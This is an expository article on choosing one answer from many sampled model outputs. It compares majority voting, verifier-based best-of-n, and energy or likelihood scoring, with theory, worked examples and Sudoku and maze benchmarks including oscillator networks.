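# Choosing among a model's answers by its own energy or likelihood, and when this beats majority voting

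## Sampling several answers and choosing one

Many machine-learning models are partly random, so they can give different answers to the same question. A language model picks each word by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same algebra problem may end in different numbers. Some puzzle-solving networks start from random internal values and fill in the same Sudoku grid differently each time. More runs make it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but the user normally wants a single answer and has no answer key to help choose it.

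A *candidate* is a complete answer from one run. A *selection rule* turns the candidates into one final answer. The simplest rule picks the most frequent answer. Another uses a separate scorer to rate the candidates. A third uses a number that the model itself produces with each answer, such as an energy or a probability. Researchers have tried such rules on logic puzzles, on mathematics problems for language models and on predicting protein shapes.

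### The selection rules

*Majority voting* takes the answer that occurs most often among the candidates. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) writes n_a for the number of candidates that end in answer a, so the vote returns the a with the largest n_a. The winner needs only more votes than any other answer, which can be well under half of the total. For language models, this rule is called *self-consistency*. It uses only the final answers, not the working that led to them.

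In *best-of-n* selection, a scorer rates n candidates and the highest-rated one is chosen. The scorer is usually a *verifier*, a model or program separate from the model that produced the candidates. For Sudoku, a short program that checks the rows, columns and boxes is a perfect verifier. For a math word problem, the verifier is more often a second neural network trained on solutions marked right or wrong.

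An *energy* is a single number for a question and an answer together, lower when the two fit better. *Energy voting* chooses the candidate with the lowest energy, so the name is slightly misleading because no votes are counted. The name comes from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which introduced a puzzle-solving network built from simulated oscillators. A *log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an output. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and the log-likelihood of the whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the negative of this sum is an energy, so the likeliest candidate is also the one with the lowest energy. For puzzles, many papers instead use *confidence*, which is the highest probability in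 each blank cell, averaged over the blank cells.

These rules can disagree. The invented example below has five candidates for one arithmetic problem.

| Candidate | Answer | Energy | Verifier's score | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5.1 | 0.55 | majority voting |
| 2 | 18 | 4.8 | 0.50 | majority voting |
| 3 | 18 | 5.3 | 0.52 | majority voting |
| 4 | 24 | 3.9 | 0.61 | energy voting |
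| 5 | 30 | 4.4 | 0.83 | best-of-n |

Only energy voting gets the question right if the correct answer is 24, and only majority voting does if it is 18. The three candidates that answer 18 have different energies because energy usually depends on more than the final answer. In a language model it also depends on the wording of the solution, and in a puzzle network it also depends on the internal state behind the finished grid.

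If the correct answer were 36, no rule that picks one of these candidates could succeed. No such rule can exceed the *oracle accuracy*, which is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct. Papers on language models often write it as Pass@N. Even when a candidate is correct, as Montgomery and colleagues note, the vote fails if most runs give the same wrong answer, and best-of-n fails if some wrong answer gets a very high score.

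In *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, Zhao and Tang (2026) express several of these rules as giving each candidate a number and choosing the candidate with the smallest. For confidence, the number is the negative of the mean confidence, and for majority voting, it is the negative of the candidate's agreement with the others. Energy and confidence can be computed for a single candidate, but agreement depends on what the other runs produced.

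### Energies and probabilities

The standard link between an energy and a probability, which Dai and Du take as their starting point, is

p(y|x) = exp(−E(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and E(x,y) is the energy of the pair. The exponential exp(−E(x,y)) is always positive, and it is larger when the energy is lower. Z(x), the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(−E(x,y)) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. That sum usually has far too many terms to compute. For example, a Sudoku grid with 50 blank cells has 9^50 possible fillings, or about 5 × 10^47.

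Choosing among answers to one question does not require it. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another gives

p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x) = exp(E(x,y₂) − E(x,y₁))

because the same Z(x) stands in both and cancels. Under this formula, candidate 4 in the table is exp(4.8 − 3.9), or about 2.5, times as probable as candidate 2, whatever Z(x) may be. Adding ten to the energy of every answer to a question would leave the ranking, and the probabilities, exactly as they were.

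The normalizing terms don't cancel between two different questions, because Z(x) and Z(x′) need not be equal. Consider two questions with two possible answers each. On the first, the energies are 2 and 5, and the lower-energy answer has a probability of about 0.95. On the second, the energies are 1 and 1.1, and the lower-energy answer has a probability of only about 0.52, even though its energy is the lowest of the four. A cutoff that accepts every answer with an energy below 1.5 would accept this answer and reject the one with a probability of 0.95. An energy can therefore rank the candidates for one question, but it is not the probability that a candidate is right.

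A language model is a special case because its probabilities for each next word already add up to one, so Z(x) equals one and the likelihood is a true probability. This is the probability that the model would write exactly that text, not the probability that the text is correct.

Many energies in this literature are also less closely tied to the formula. The oscillator network in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* learned only to fill in grids, and nobody fitted its energy to a probability distribution. We can still rank answers by such an energy, but we need experiments to find out whether the correct answers rank at the low end.

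A model is *well calibrated* when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cells it fills with probability 0.8 are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless for choosing among answers, because it could give every candidate for a question the same score, equal to the share of them that are correct. A badly calibrated model can still choose perfectly if it scores the right answer above the wrong ones on the same question.

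### Recurrent networks: more steps or more restarts

Much of the evidence on energies comes from small recurrent networks, which reapply the same layers again and again. Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues (2026), in *C-Voting*, write one step as

z_{t+1} = f(z_t, x)

The *latent state* z is an array with a group of numbers for each cell of the puzzle. Every step uses the same network f, with the same weights, and takes the puzzle x as input. After the last step, a final layer turns each cell's numbers into probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, and the candidate consists of the most probable digit in each cell.

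To produce different candidates, a model usually draws a new random starting state z_0 for each run, from which the network may reach a different grid. The best-known early model of this kind, HRM (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025), keeps its starting state fixed, so every run gives the same answer. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues, 2026) instead adds random noise to the steps of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller successor to HRM with the same limitation.

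*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) describes two ways to use extra computation in such a network. *Depth* is the number of steps D in one run, and *breadth* is the number of restarts B, so the total computation is roughly D × B steps. On Sudoku, each step is equivalent to 42 layers, so a run of 1,024 steps is equivalent to 43,008 layers, although the network has only two layers' worth of weights to learn. The paper's best Sudoku result used 64 steps and 128 restarts, or 8,192 steps per puzzle.

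Depth, or running more steps, gives a single run longer to revise its answer, but it doesn't help once the run has settled in a *spurious attractor*, a stable state that decodes to a wrong answer. A restart may reach a better state. Unlike steps, restarts can also run in parallel, and Kubo and colleagues argue that they can still raise accuracy when further steps no longer do. Breadth, or running more restarts, produces many answers and so needs a selection rule.

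The recurrence supplies two more scores. The *residual* is the size of f(z, x) − z, which measures how much the state would change in one more step, so a small residual means that the run has settled. The *halting score*, as Corbett and colleagues describe it, is the output of a small extra part of the network trained to predict whether the current answer matches the solution. It was originally used to stop a run early, but it could also be used to rank finished candidates.

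### The puzzle test sets

Sudoku is useful to researchers because a program can check a finished grid at once, so they can measure quickly and with certainty how often the lowest energy belongs to a correct grid. The same check means that nobody needs an energy to solve Sudoku itself. The usual measure is *exact accuracy*, also called board accuracy, which is the share of puzzles in which every cell is right. This measure is strict, since a network that got each of 50 blank cells right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 61% of its grids correctly.

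The easiest of the recurring Sudoku sets has 10,000 boards with 31 to 42 given digits, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Networks trained on this set are then tested on *Sudoku-hard*, which is harder because its boards have only 17 to 34 given digits. The number of given digits is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. A puzzle needs at least 17 to have a unique solution, but *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* notes that many 17-digit puzzles can be solved by quite direct reasoning.

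That paper introduced *Sudoku-Extreme* and measured difficulty by how often a good solving program has to guess and backtrack. Puzzles in *Sudoku-Extreme* average 22 times each, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. The standard training set has 1,000 puzzles, which researchers expand to about a million by relabelling digits and swapping rows or columns in ways that keep the puzzle valid. The test set has 422,786 puzzles.

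The task in *Maze-Hard*, from the same paper, is to find a shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. There are 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing, and every shortest path is longer than 110 steps. Most of these mazes have several equally short paths, but the dataset includes only one, and the usual scoring counts the others as wrong. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) report that their own network matched the recorded path in 87.4% of mazes and found some shortest path in 94.1%. The usual scoring can therefore penalize a selection rule for choosing a shortest path other than the recorded one.

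To remove the ambiguity, Huang and colleagues built *Maze-Unique*, in which only one path joins the start to the goal. It also has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) explains that on this set a valid path, a shortest path and an exact match with the recorded answer are the same thing. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers Maze-Unique to Maze-Hard for that reason.

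### Comparing scores between papers

Scores reported under the same dataset name are often not comparable, partly because the training data differ. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports results for Sudoku-Extreme after training on 5,000 original puzzles with 200 variants of each, instead of the standard 1,000 puzzles with 1,000 variants of each. The total is the same, but it comes from five times as many original puzzles. *Flow Reasoning Models* uses its own sample of 1,000 puzzles, balanced by difficulty.

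The test sets differ too. Kubo and colleagues test on only 1,000 of the 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme boards. Corbett and colleagues give one score for a general test set and another for only the puzzles that the unmodified network fails. With 64 steps and 128 restarts, Huang and colleagues report 99.8% on the full test set but 97.9% on Sudoku-Lite, a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles. Chen and colleagues got 99.2% when they ran the released network with 128 restarts on the first 2,048 puzzles in the test set, which they also call Sudoku-Lite. The choice of puzzles can therefore change the score by nearly two points, as much as many of the gaps between selection rules.

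Maze scores are even harder to compare. Huang and colleagues deliberately used a small network on Maze-Unique, because larger ones solved almost every maze and left no room to see what extra computation does. Comparing its 93.0% with scores on Maze-Hard is therefore of little use.

Chen and colleagues use "Pass@n" for the accuracy of the lowest-energy candidate among n, whereas most papers on language models use it for oracle accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if any candidate is correct. Chen and colleagues also sometimes compare their own network using energy voting with a rival network using majority voting, so a difference in score could come from the network or the rule. A fairer test of the rules gives each one the same candidates. Zhao and Tang do this with 128 candidates per puzzle and report the pool's oracle accuracy beside each rule's score, which separates bad choices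 from puzzles where no candidate was correct.

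## When the best-scored answer beats the majority

As the number of candidates grows, majority voting settles on the answer the model gives most often, while energy voting settles on the lowest-energy answer the model can produce. With many candidates, energy voting therefore beats majority voting on a question when the correct answer has the lowest energy but isn't the most common. It loses when the correct answer is the most common but some wrong answer has a lower energy.

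The results below assume that runs are independent and that, on a given question, every run has the same chance of giving a particular answer.

### The limit of the vote

Let the *margin* γ be the probability of the most common answer minus that of the runner-up, and let M be the number of possible answers. If γ is above zero, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among n candidates returns the most common answer with probability at least

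1 − (M − 1) · exp(−nγ²/2)

The proof compares the most common answer with one rival at a time. Each candidate scores +1 if it gives the most common answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise, so the expected score per candidate is at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent terms strays from its expected value, limits the probability that the total is zero or less to at most exp(−nγ²/2). Summing this bound over the M − 1 rivals gives the result. Halving the margin γ quadruples the number of candidates needed for the same guarantee.

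The theorem holds whether the most common answer is right or wrong. With two possible answers, the correct one is more common exactly when a single run is right more than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) identifies this threshold with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a large jury converges on the truth if its jurors are better than chance and on the falsehood if they are worse. If a single run is right 60% of the time, a vote among 101 candidates is right about 98% of the time. If a single run is right 40% of the time, the vote is right about 2% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes.

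Accuracy over a whole test set can rise with the first few votes and then fall. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, and a single run is right 80% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the other half. One run has an accuracy of 62.5%. A vote among 11 candidates reaches 68% because it is almost always right on the easier half. With 101 candidates, accuracy drops to 58%, and it approaches 50% as the vote becomes certain to be wrong on the harder half. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that such reversals happen because, as the number of votes grows, extra votes matter most on the questions where a single run is right about half the time. Researchers had already seen accuracy rise and fall this way with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on multiple-choice physics questions.

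### The limit of the lowest energy

If one run produces a candidate with probability π, then n runs produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^n. For any π above zero, this approaches one as n grows, so the lowest energy in the pool falls towards the lowest the model can reach. How often the model gives an answer affects only how many runs this takes. A candidate with π = 0.001 needs about 3,000 runs to appear with 95% probability.

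In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) develop this into a theory for a language model that scores its answers by log-likelihood. Finding the likeliest response directly can be computationally intractable, but computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. A model can therefore draw N responses, keep the likeliest and train on it, so that it later gives such responses in a single run. The number of responses it must draw depends on the *coverage coefficient* C, the average over questions of 1/π(y\*), where y\* is the likeliest response to the question and π(y\*) is the model's probability of giving it.

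The paper proves that, up to a constant, (C/ε) · log(2/δ) responses per question are enough for the trained model to give the likeliest response, y\*, with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. This assumes enough training questions and a model flexible enough to imitate the selected responses. For the selection step, at most a fraction ε of questions can have 1/π(y\*) above C/ε, since otherwise the average would exceed C. On the remaining questions, sampling the stated number of responses misses y\* with probability at most δ/2. The paper also proves that any method that only samples responses and reads their likelihoods needs a total number of samples that grows with C.

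These guarantees are about reaching the likeliest response. The theory simply assumes that this response is also a good one.

### A rare wrong answer with a very good score

Suppose that a run is correct with probability p. With probability e it gives a *trap*, a wrong answer with a lower energy than every correct candidate. All other wrong answers have higher energies than the correct ones. Energy voting is then right when the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no trap. The probability of no trap in n runs is (1 − e)^n, and the probability of neither a trap nor a correct candidate is (1 − e − p)^n. Subtracting gives

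P(right) = (1 − e)^n − (1 − e − p)^n

The table shows the results for p = 0.3.

| Candidates | Oracle accuracy | Energy voting, e = 0.01 | Energy voting, e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

With e = 0.01, accuracy peaks at ten candidates. Beyond that, the next candidate is more likely to spoil the selection with a trap than to supply a missing correct answer. For large n, the formula is close to exp(−en), so if traps are ten times rarer, n can be ten times larger before accuracy falls to the same level.

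The traps barely affect the vote, since they make up only 1% of the candidates. Whether the vote is right depends mostly on how the other wrong answers are spread. It tends to be right if none of them has a share of 30% or more, and wrong if one has a share of 40%.

With many candidates, the extreme tail of the score matters more than how well the score separates right from wrong on average. The usual measure of separation is how often a random correct candidate scores better than a random wrong one. For the energy with e = 0.01, this happens 98.6% of the time, because only one in 70 wrong candidates is a trap, but the accuracy of energy voting still tends to zero as n grows. The reverse is also possible. Suppose that 1% of runs give a correct candidate with the lowest energy of all, while another 29% give correct candidates with higher energies than every wrong one. A correct candidate then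 scores better in only about 3% of comparisons, but energy voting is right with probability 0.63 at n = 100 and almost always at n = 1,000.

### How the tails compete

Real scores rarely separate traps from other answers so neatly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats the general case, in which correct candidates have one distribution of scores and wrong candidates have another. Higher scores are better, as with the negative of an energy. The selected candidate is correct when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

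For large n, extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many random draws, approximates the highest score among the correct candidates and the highest among the wrong ones. As n grows, accuracy tends to one if the correct candidates dominate the upper tail, to zero if the wrong ones do, and to a value in between only if the two tails are balanced.

Bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions show why. The highest of m draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

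μ + σ · √(2 ln m)

As more candidates are sampled, the mean stays fixed while σ multiplies a growing term, so the highest score eventually comes from the group with the larger spread. If the wrong candidates' scores are more spread out, the top-scored answer can be wrong even when correct candidates score higher on average.

Small n follows a different condition. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. The score makes a difference only when one of the two is right and the other wrong, and a coin toss would then already be right half the time. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and fall later. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong candidates catch up at about

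n\* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This number is extremely sensitive to the spread. Let the means differ by 1 and let σ_c be 1. If σ_w is 1.5, n\* is about 7, and if σ_w is 1.2, it is about 270,000. A correct candidate outscores a wrong one 71% of the time in one case and 74% in the other, so a test on pairs would hardly tell these two scores apart.

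Yano and colleagues found this dangerous combination when they scored answers to mathematics and programming problems with six reward models, networks trained to rate answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had larger variance. Even when correct answers dominate the highest scores, the chance of selecting a wrong one under Gaussian scores shrinks only as a power of n, the number of candidates. The chance that no candidate is correct shrinks exponentially, so selection can be far less accurate than an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

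They also propose a way to stop sampling in time. It fits two Gaussians to the scores for one question and stops once n passes the estimated n\*. This needs no answer key, but it relies on the assumption that the Gaussian with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers.

Some wrong candidates win only because the score is noisy. If a language model rates its own solutions, for instance, the same solution may get a different rating each time. Let r be the probability that the scorer ranks a particular wrong candidate above a particular correct one. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, write it as

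r = r² + r(1 − r)

where r² is the squared bias and r(1 − r) is the variance. Averaging many ratings pushes r towards 0 or 1. The variance then vanishes, but a pair that the scorer usually gets wrong becomes a pair that it always gets wrong. By extrapolating from their experiments on mathematics, programming and puzzles, they estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the computation grows. Rating the candidates again can remove accidental traps, but not the ones that the scorer consistently prefers.

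### How much an imperfect score can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how bad selection can get when the scorer is accurate on average. They assume that every answer has a true quality between 0 and R, and that the scorer estimates it with a mean squared error of ε² over the answers the model produces. The scores may come from a separate model or from the model itself. They compare the selected answer with an ideal policy's answer, using a coverage number C that is larger when the model rarely gives the ideal policy's answers. If the ideal policy gives only the model's correct answers, in the same proportions as the model does, C is 1/p, where p is the probability that the model answers correctly.

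Once n is somewhat larger than C, the expected shortfall in quality is at most, leaving out constants and logarithms,

R·C/n + √(n·ε²)

As the number of candidates n grows, R·C/n falls because the set is more likely to include a good answer, but √(n·ε²) rises because the scorer has more chances to make a large error. The largest error among n candidates is at most the square root of the sum of their squared errors, and that sum has an expected value of n·ε².

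The rare-trap example fits this bound. Suppose correct candidates score just under 1, traps score 1 and all other answers score 0, while the true quality is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The mean squared error is about e, or 0.01. At n = 100, the term √(n·ε²) reaches 1, which corresponds to a complete loss, while the actual accuracy has fallen to 0.37.

The bound is lowest when n is about (R·C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) when C and R are fixed. The paper proves that best-of-n cannot guarantee anything better than this for any n, and that in some cases the shortfall does grow like √(n·ε²). The best that any method can guarantee is a shortfall of order √(C·ε²), which is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01.

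Best-of-n does reach the better rate under the stricter condition that the ideal policy gives no answer more than C∞ times as often as the model does. The right number of candidates is then C∞ · ln(R/ε), up to a constant. In the rare-trap example, C∞ is also 1/p, and the formula gives about 8, close to the true optimum of 10.

The same paper proposes an alternative that doesn't get worse than its guarantee as n grows, called *inference-time pessimism*. Instead of always taking the highest score, it accepts candidates at random so that each answer appears with its original probability multiplied by

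max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The user chooses β, and λ makes the new probabilities sum to one. Because the scores are bounded, the multiplier is too, so an answer the model rarely gives stays fairly rare however well it scores. In the rare-trap example with β = 0.2, the low-scoring answers drop out, and correct candidates and traps get nearly the same multiplier of about 3.2. The chosen answer is then correct with probability about 0.30/0.31, or 97%, for any large n. β is hard to choose because its best value depends on ε and C, which the user may not know.

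### One likely solution against many unlikely ones

A majority vote and a likelihood score can disagree even though both come from the same probabilities, because a language model may reach one answer through many different solutions. Suppose it reaches answer A by a single solution with probability 0.10, and answer B by thirty solutions with probability 0.02 each. The remaining 0.30 is spread over rare solutions with other answers.

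Answer B has a total probability of 0.60, so majority voting picks B. The most likely single solution leads to A and has an energy of −ln 0.10, or 2.3, compared with 3.9 for each solution that leads to B. Energy voting picks A as soon as one run produces that solution, which has an 88% chance of happening within 20 runs.

The probabilities don't show which rule is right. The thirty solutions may be different valid derivations of the correct answer, or thirty wordings of the same mistake. The two rules can disagree only when no single solution has a probability above one half, because the answer of a solution above one half also wins more than half of the votes. Sampling is unnecessary in that case, as *Self-Improvement in Language Models* points out. Each word of such a solution must have a probability above one half given the words before it, so picking the most probable next word every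 time produces the whole solution.

### Weighting each vote by its energy

A *score-weighted vote* lies between the two rules. Each candidate i has an answer a_i and an energy E_i, and the total for answer a is

W(a) = Σ exp(−E_i/T), summed over the candidates with a_i = a

The answer with the largest total wins. The *temperature* T is a positive number that sets how much the energy counts. When T is very large, every weight is close to 1, so each answer's total is close to its number of votes. When T is close to zero, the lowest-energy candidate has a far larger weight than any other. Dividing every weight by the largest one gives that candidate a weight of 1, while a candidate whose energy is higher by d gets a weight of exp(−d/T), which tends to zero as T does.

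In the previous section's arithmetic example, three of the five candidates answered 18, and the lowest-energy candidate answered 24. When each weight is divided by the largest, the total for 18 at T = 1 is 0.96, just below the total of 1 for 24. At T = 1.1, the total for 18 rises to 1.06, and 18 wins.

With many candidates, an answer's total weight divided by n approaches its probability times the average weight of its candidates. Weighting the vote therefore amounts to multiplying the model's own distribution by exp(−E/T), a form that Dai and Du call a *residual* energy-based model. If the energy is the negative log-likelihood, a solution with probability π contributes π^(1+1/T). In the many-solutions example, A has a total of 0.10^(1+1/T) and B has 30 × 0.02^(1+1/T). These are equal at T ≈ 0.90, so the weighted vote converges to B above that temperature and to A below it.

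An intermediate temperature can succeed where both extremes fail. Suppose that the correct answer has probability 0.3. One wrong answer has probability 0.5 and an energy higher by 2, and a trap has probability 0.01 and an energy lower by 1. As n grows, the plain vote settles on the popular wrong answer and energy voting settles on the trap. At T = 1, relative to the weight of a correct candidate, the totals per candidate are

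- 0.30 for the correct answer
- 0.5 · exp(−2), or 0.07, for the popular wrong answer
- 0.01 · exp(1), or 0.03, for the trap

The correct answer wins however many candidates there are. The trap would win at this temperature only if its energy were lower than the correct answer's by more than ln(0.3/0.01), or about 3.4. The best temperature depends on these energy gaps, so it has to be tuned on questions with known answers.

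### Estimating probabilities from a few samples

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, look at how quickly each rule gets a good estimate of the probabilities it relies on. They measure the squared difference between the estimate and a target I, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the vote, the estimate is an answer's share of the n candidates. If its true probability is p, the expected squared error is

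p(1 − p)/n + (p − I)²

The first part is the ordinary sampling variance of a share. The second, which they call the *model error*, remains even with unlimited samples. For the likelihood, p is the probability of one particular solution. The model either produces this solution, and its exact probability is then known, or misses it in all n runs, with probability (1 − p)^n, and the estimate is zero. This gives

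(1 − p)^n · p(2I − p) + (p − I)²

Here the sampling part shrinks exponentially rather than as 1/n. To keep this speed while pooling solutions as the vote does, Zhou and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the distinct solutions that lead to each answer. With enough samples, this gives 0.10 for A and 0.60 for B in the many-solutions example, so it picks B, as the vote does.

An exponential rate can still be slow in practice. After 10 runs, the model has produced on average only 5.5 of the thirty solutions for B, so the expected sum is 0.11 instead of 0.60, while the vote share is typically off by only about 0.15. By 200 runs the sum is the better estimate, with a typical error of about 0.02, compared with 0.035 for the share. Real solutions are much longer and far less probable than these. A solution of 200 words, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in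 a billion, so a few dozen samples cover almost none of an answer's probability. Zhou and colleagues note that the exponential advantage disappears when probabilities are very small.

They therefore also discard low-probability solutions. With this step, their rule beat the plain vote by an average of 1.3 percentage points over four mathematics datasets. Their theorem on discarding assumes a cutoff equal to the probability of the correct answer, which nobody knows in practice, so they estimate the cutoff from the spread of the sampled probabilities.

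Zhou and colleagues also prove that the vote's model error is never larger than the likelihood's, but only if every wrong solution leads to a different answer. That assumption rules out a popular wrong answer, which is what makes the vote fail. The comparison also counts one error per solution for the likelihood but one per answer for the vote, so thirty correct solutions add thirty errors to the likelihood's total and only one to the vote's. Neither a smaller squared error nor better calibration guarantees a better choice.

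### How many lost votes a score could rescue

Whether a score beats the vote over a whole test set depends on the questions where the two disagree. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call it a *rescue* when another method replaces a wrong majority answer with the correct one, and a *regression* when it replaces a correct majority answer with a wrong one. With R rescues and D regressions on N questions, accuracy changes by

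(R − D)/N

Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing.

They measured how often choosing a different candidate could correct a wrong majority vote, using three openly available reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions and drawing 16 candidates each time. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one candidate was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was therefore available only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

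A perfect selection rule would gain 9.3 percentage points over majority voting on these candidates. An imperfect rule can easily lose that gain, because the majority answer is correct more than eight times as often as it is wrong with a correct candidate available. A score that found the correct answer in half of those correctable cases would lose its whole advantage if it also overturned about 6% of the correct majority answers.

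## Oscillator networks on Sudoku: choosing the lowest energy

The term "energy voting" comes from experiments with AKOrN, the network of simulated oscillators from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. Choosing the lowest-energy grid from 100 runs raised AKOrN's accuracy on Sudoku-hard boards from 51.7% to 74.0%. Another version of the network was almost as accurate in a single run, but the same rule did not improve its accuracy.

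### Oscillators as neurons

The Kuramoto model, which dates from 1975, describes how oscillators such as flashing fireflies fall into step with each other. Each oscillator i has a phase θ_i, an angle that gives its position in its cycle. The phase changes at the rate

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j J_ij · sin(θ_j − θ_i)

The *natural frequency* ω_i is the speed at which oscillator i would turn on its own. The *coupling* J_ij is how strongly oscillator j influences oscillator i. A positive coupling turns i towards the phase of j, and a negative one turns it away.

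AKOrN replaces the angle with a vector x_i that has N coordinates and a length of 1, so each oscillator is an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. The couplings J_ij become N × N matrices. Each oscillator also has a *stimulus* c_i, a vector that the network computes from the puzzle and keeps fixed during the run. Together, the stimulus and the other oscillators exert a pull of

y_i = c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j

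A pull along the arrow cannot turn it, so only the part at right angles to the arrow counts:

Proj(y_i) = y_i − ⟨y_i, x_i⟩ x_i

Here ⟨y_i, x_i⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors. The counterpart of the natural frequency is Ω_i x_i, where Ω_i is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. This term rotates the oscillator regardless of the others. In each step, the network adds the two movements, multiplies them by a step size γ and rescales the result to length 1:

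x_i ← normalize( x_i + γ · (Ω_i x_i + Proj(y_i)) )

Training sets γ, the couplings and the rotation matrices.

For example, a single oscillator with two coordinates, no rotation and a step size of 0.5 starts at (1, 0) and has the stimulus (1, 1). The part of the pull at right angles to the arrow is (0, 1), so the arrow moves to (1, 0.5), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling. The arrow has turned 27° towards the stimulus, which lies at 45°.

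### The energy and its guarantee

The energy of a whole set of oscillators is

E = −½ Σ_ij x_iᵀ J_ij x_j − Σ_i c_iᵀ x_i

The second sum is lower when the oscillators point in the same direction as their stimuli. In the example, E falls from −1 to −1.34 in one step, and the lowest possible value is −1.41. The first sum is lower when pairs of oscillators have the relative positions that their couplings favour. Two oscillators with a coupling of 1 in both directions contribute minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 when they are aligned and +1 when they are opposed.

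The paper proves that the motion never raises this energy if three conditions hold:

- each coupling is a single number rather than a general matrix, and it is the same in both directions
- all oscillators have the same rotation matrix Ω
- Ω c_i = 0 for every stimulus, so the rotation leaves the stimuli where they are

Under these conditions, the rate of change of the energy is

dE/dt = −Σ_i ⟨y_i, Ω x_i⟩ − Σ_i ‖Proj(y_i)‖²

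The first sum is zero because rotating all the oscillators together doesn't change the angles between them, and the third condition ensures that it doesn't change their alignment with the stimuli either. The second sum consists of squares, so the energy can only fall or stay the same. An appendix gives a looser sufficient condition on how the full matrices of couplings and rotations combine. Both proofs assume continuous motion, but the network moves in finite steps, and a large enough step could overshoot and raise the energy even if all the conditions held.

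Without the guarantee, the energy can leave out much of what drives the oscillators. E doesn't include the rotation term, and one-sided influences drop out too. If oscillator 1 is attracted to oscillator 2 with a coupling of 1, while oscillator 2 is repelled by oscillator 1 with a coupling of −1, the two contributions to E cancel at any angle between them. Oscillator 1 can then follow oscillator 2 around the sphere indefinitely while the pair's contribution to E stays at zero.

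### The Sudoku network

The version of AKOrN that solves Sudoku doesn't meet these conditions. Its couplings come from *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences each other part in transformers, the networks behind most language models. The network recomputes the couplings from the current oscillators at every step, so they change as the oscillators move, and they are not the same in both directions. The paper calls it "unclear" whether E is a proper energy in this case, but reports that in practice E still fell fairly steadily and became stable after a number of steps.

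The network represents each of the 81 cells with 128 oscillators of four coordinates each (512 numbers), which makes 10,368 oscillators for the board. Oscillators in cells with a given digit start in the direction of their stimuli, while those in blank cells start in random directions that differ from run to run. After the last step, a readout layer forms weighted sums of the oscillators and takes the length of each sum. These lengths can stay the same when all the oscillators rotate together, so the answer can depend only on their relative directions. A final layer turns the lengths into a probability for each digit in each cell.

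The poster *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons (AKOrN)*, by Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, describes the training task as classifying the digits in the blank squares. The training penalizes the network for giving the correct digit a low probability after 16 steps. It uses neither the energy nor the rules of Sudoku, so nothing in it pushes the energy to be lower for correct grids than for wrong ones.

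In *Solving Sudoku Using Oscillatory Neural Networks*, Porfir, Haverkort and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and wrote the puzzle's rules into the couplings. Their network has one oscillator per cell, whose phase represents a digit. It works mainly on boards with up to 20 blank cells, whereas the boards in Sudoku-hard have 47 to 64.

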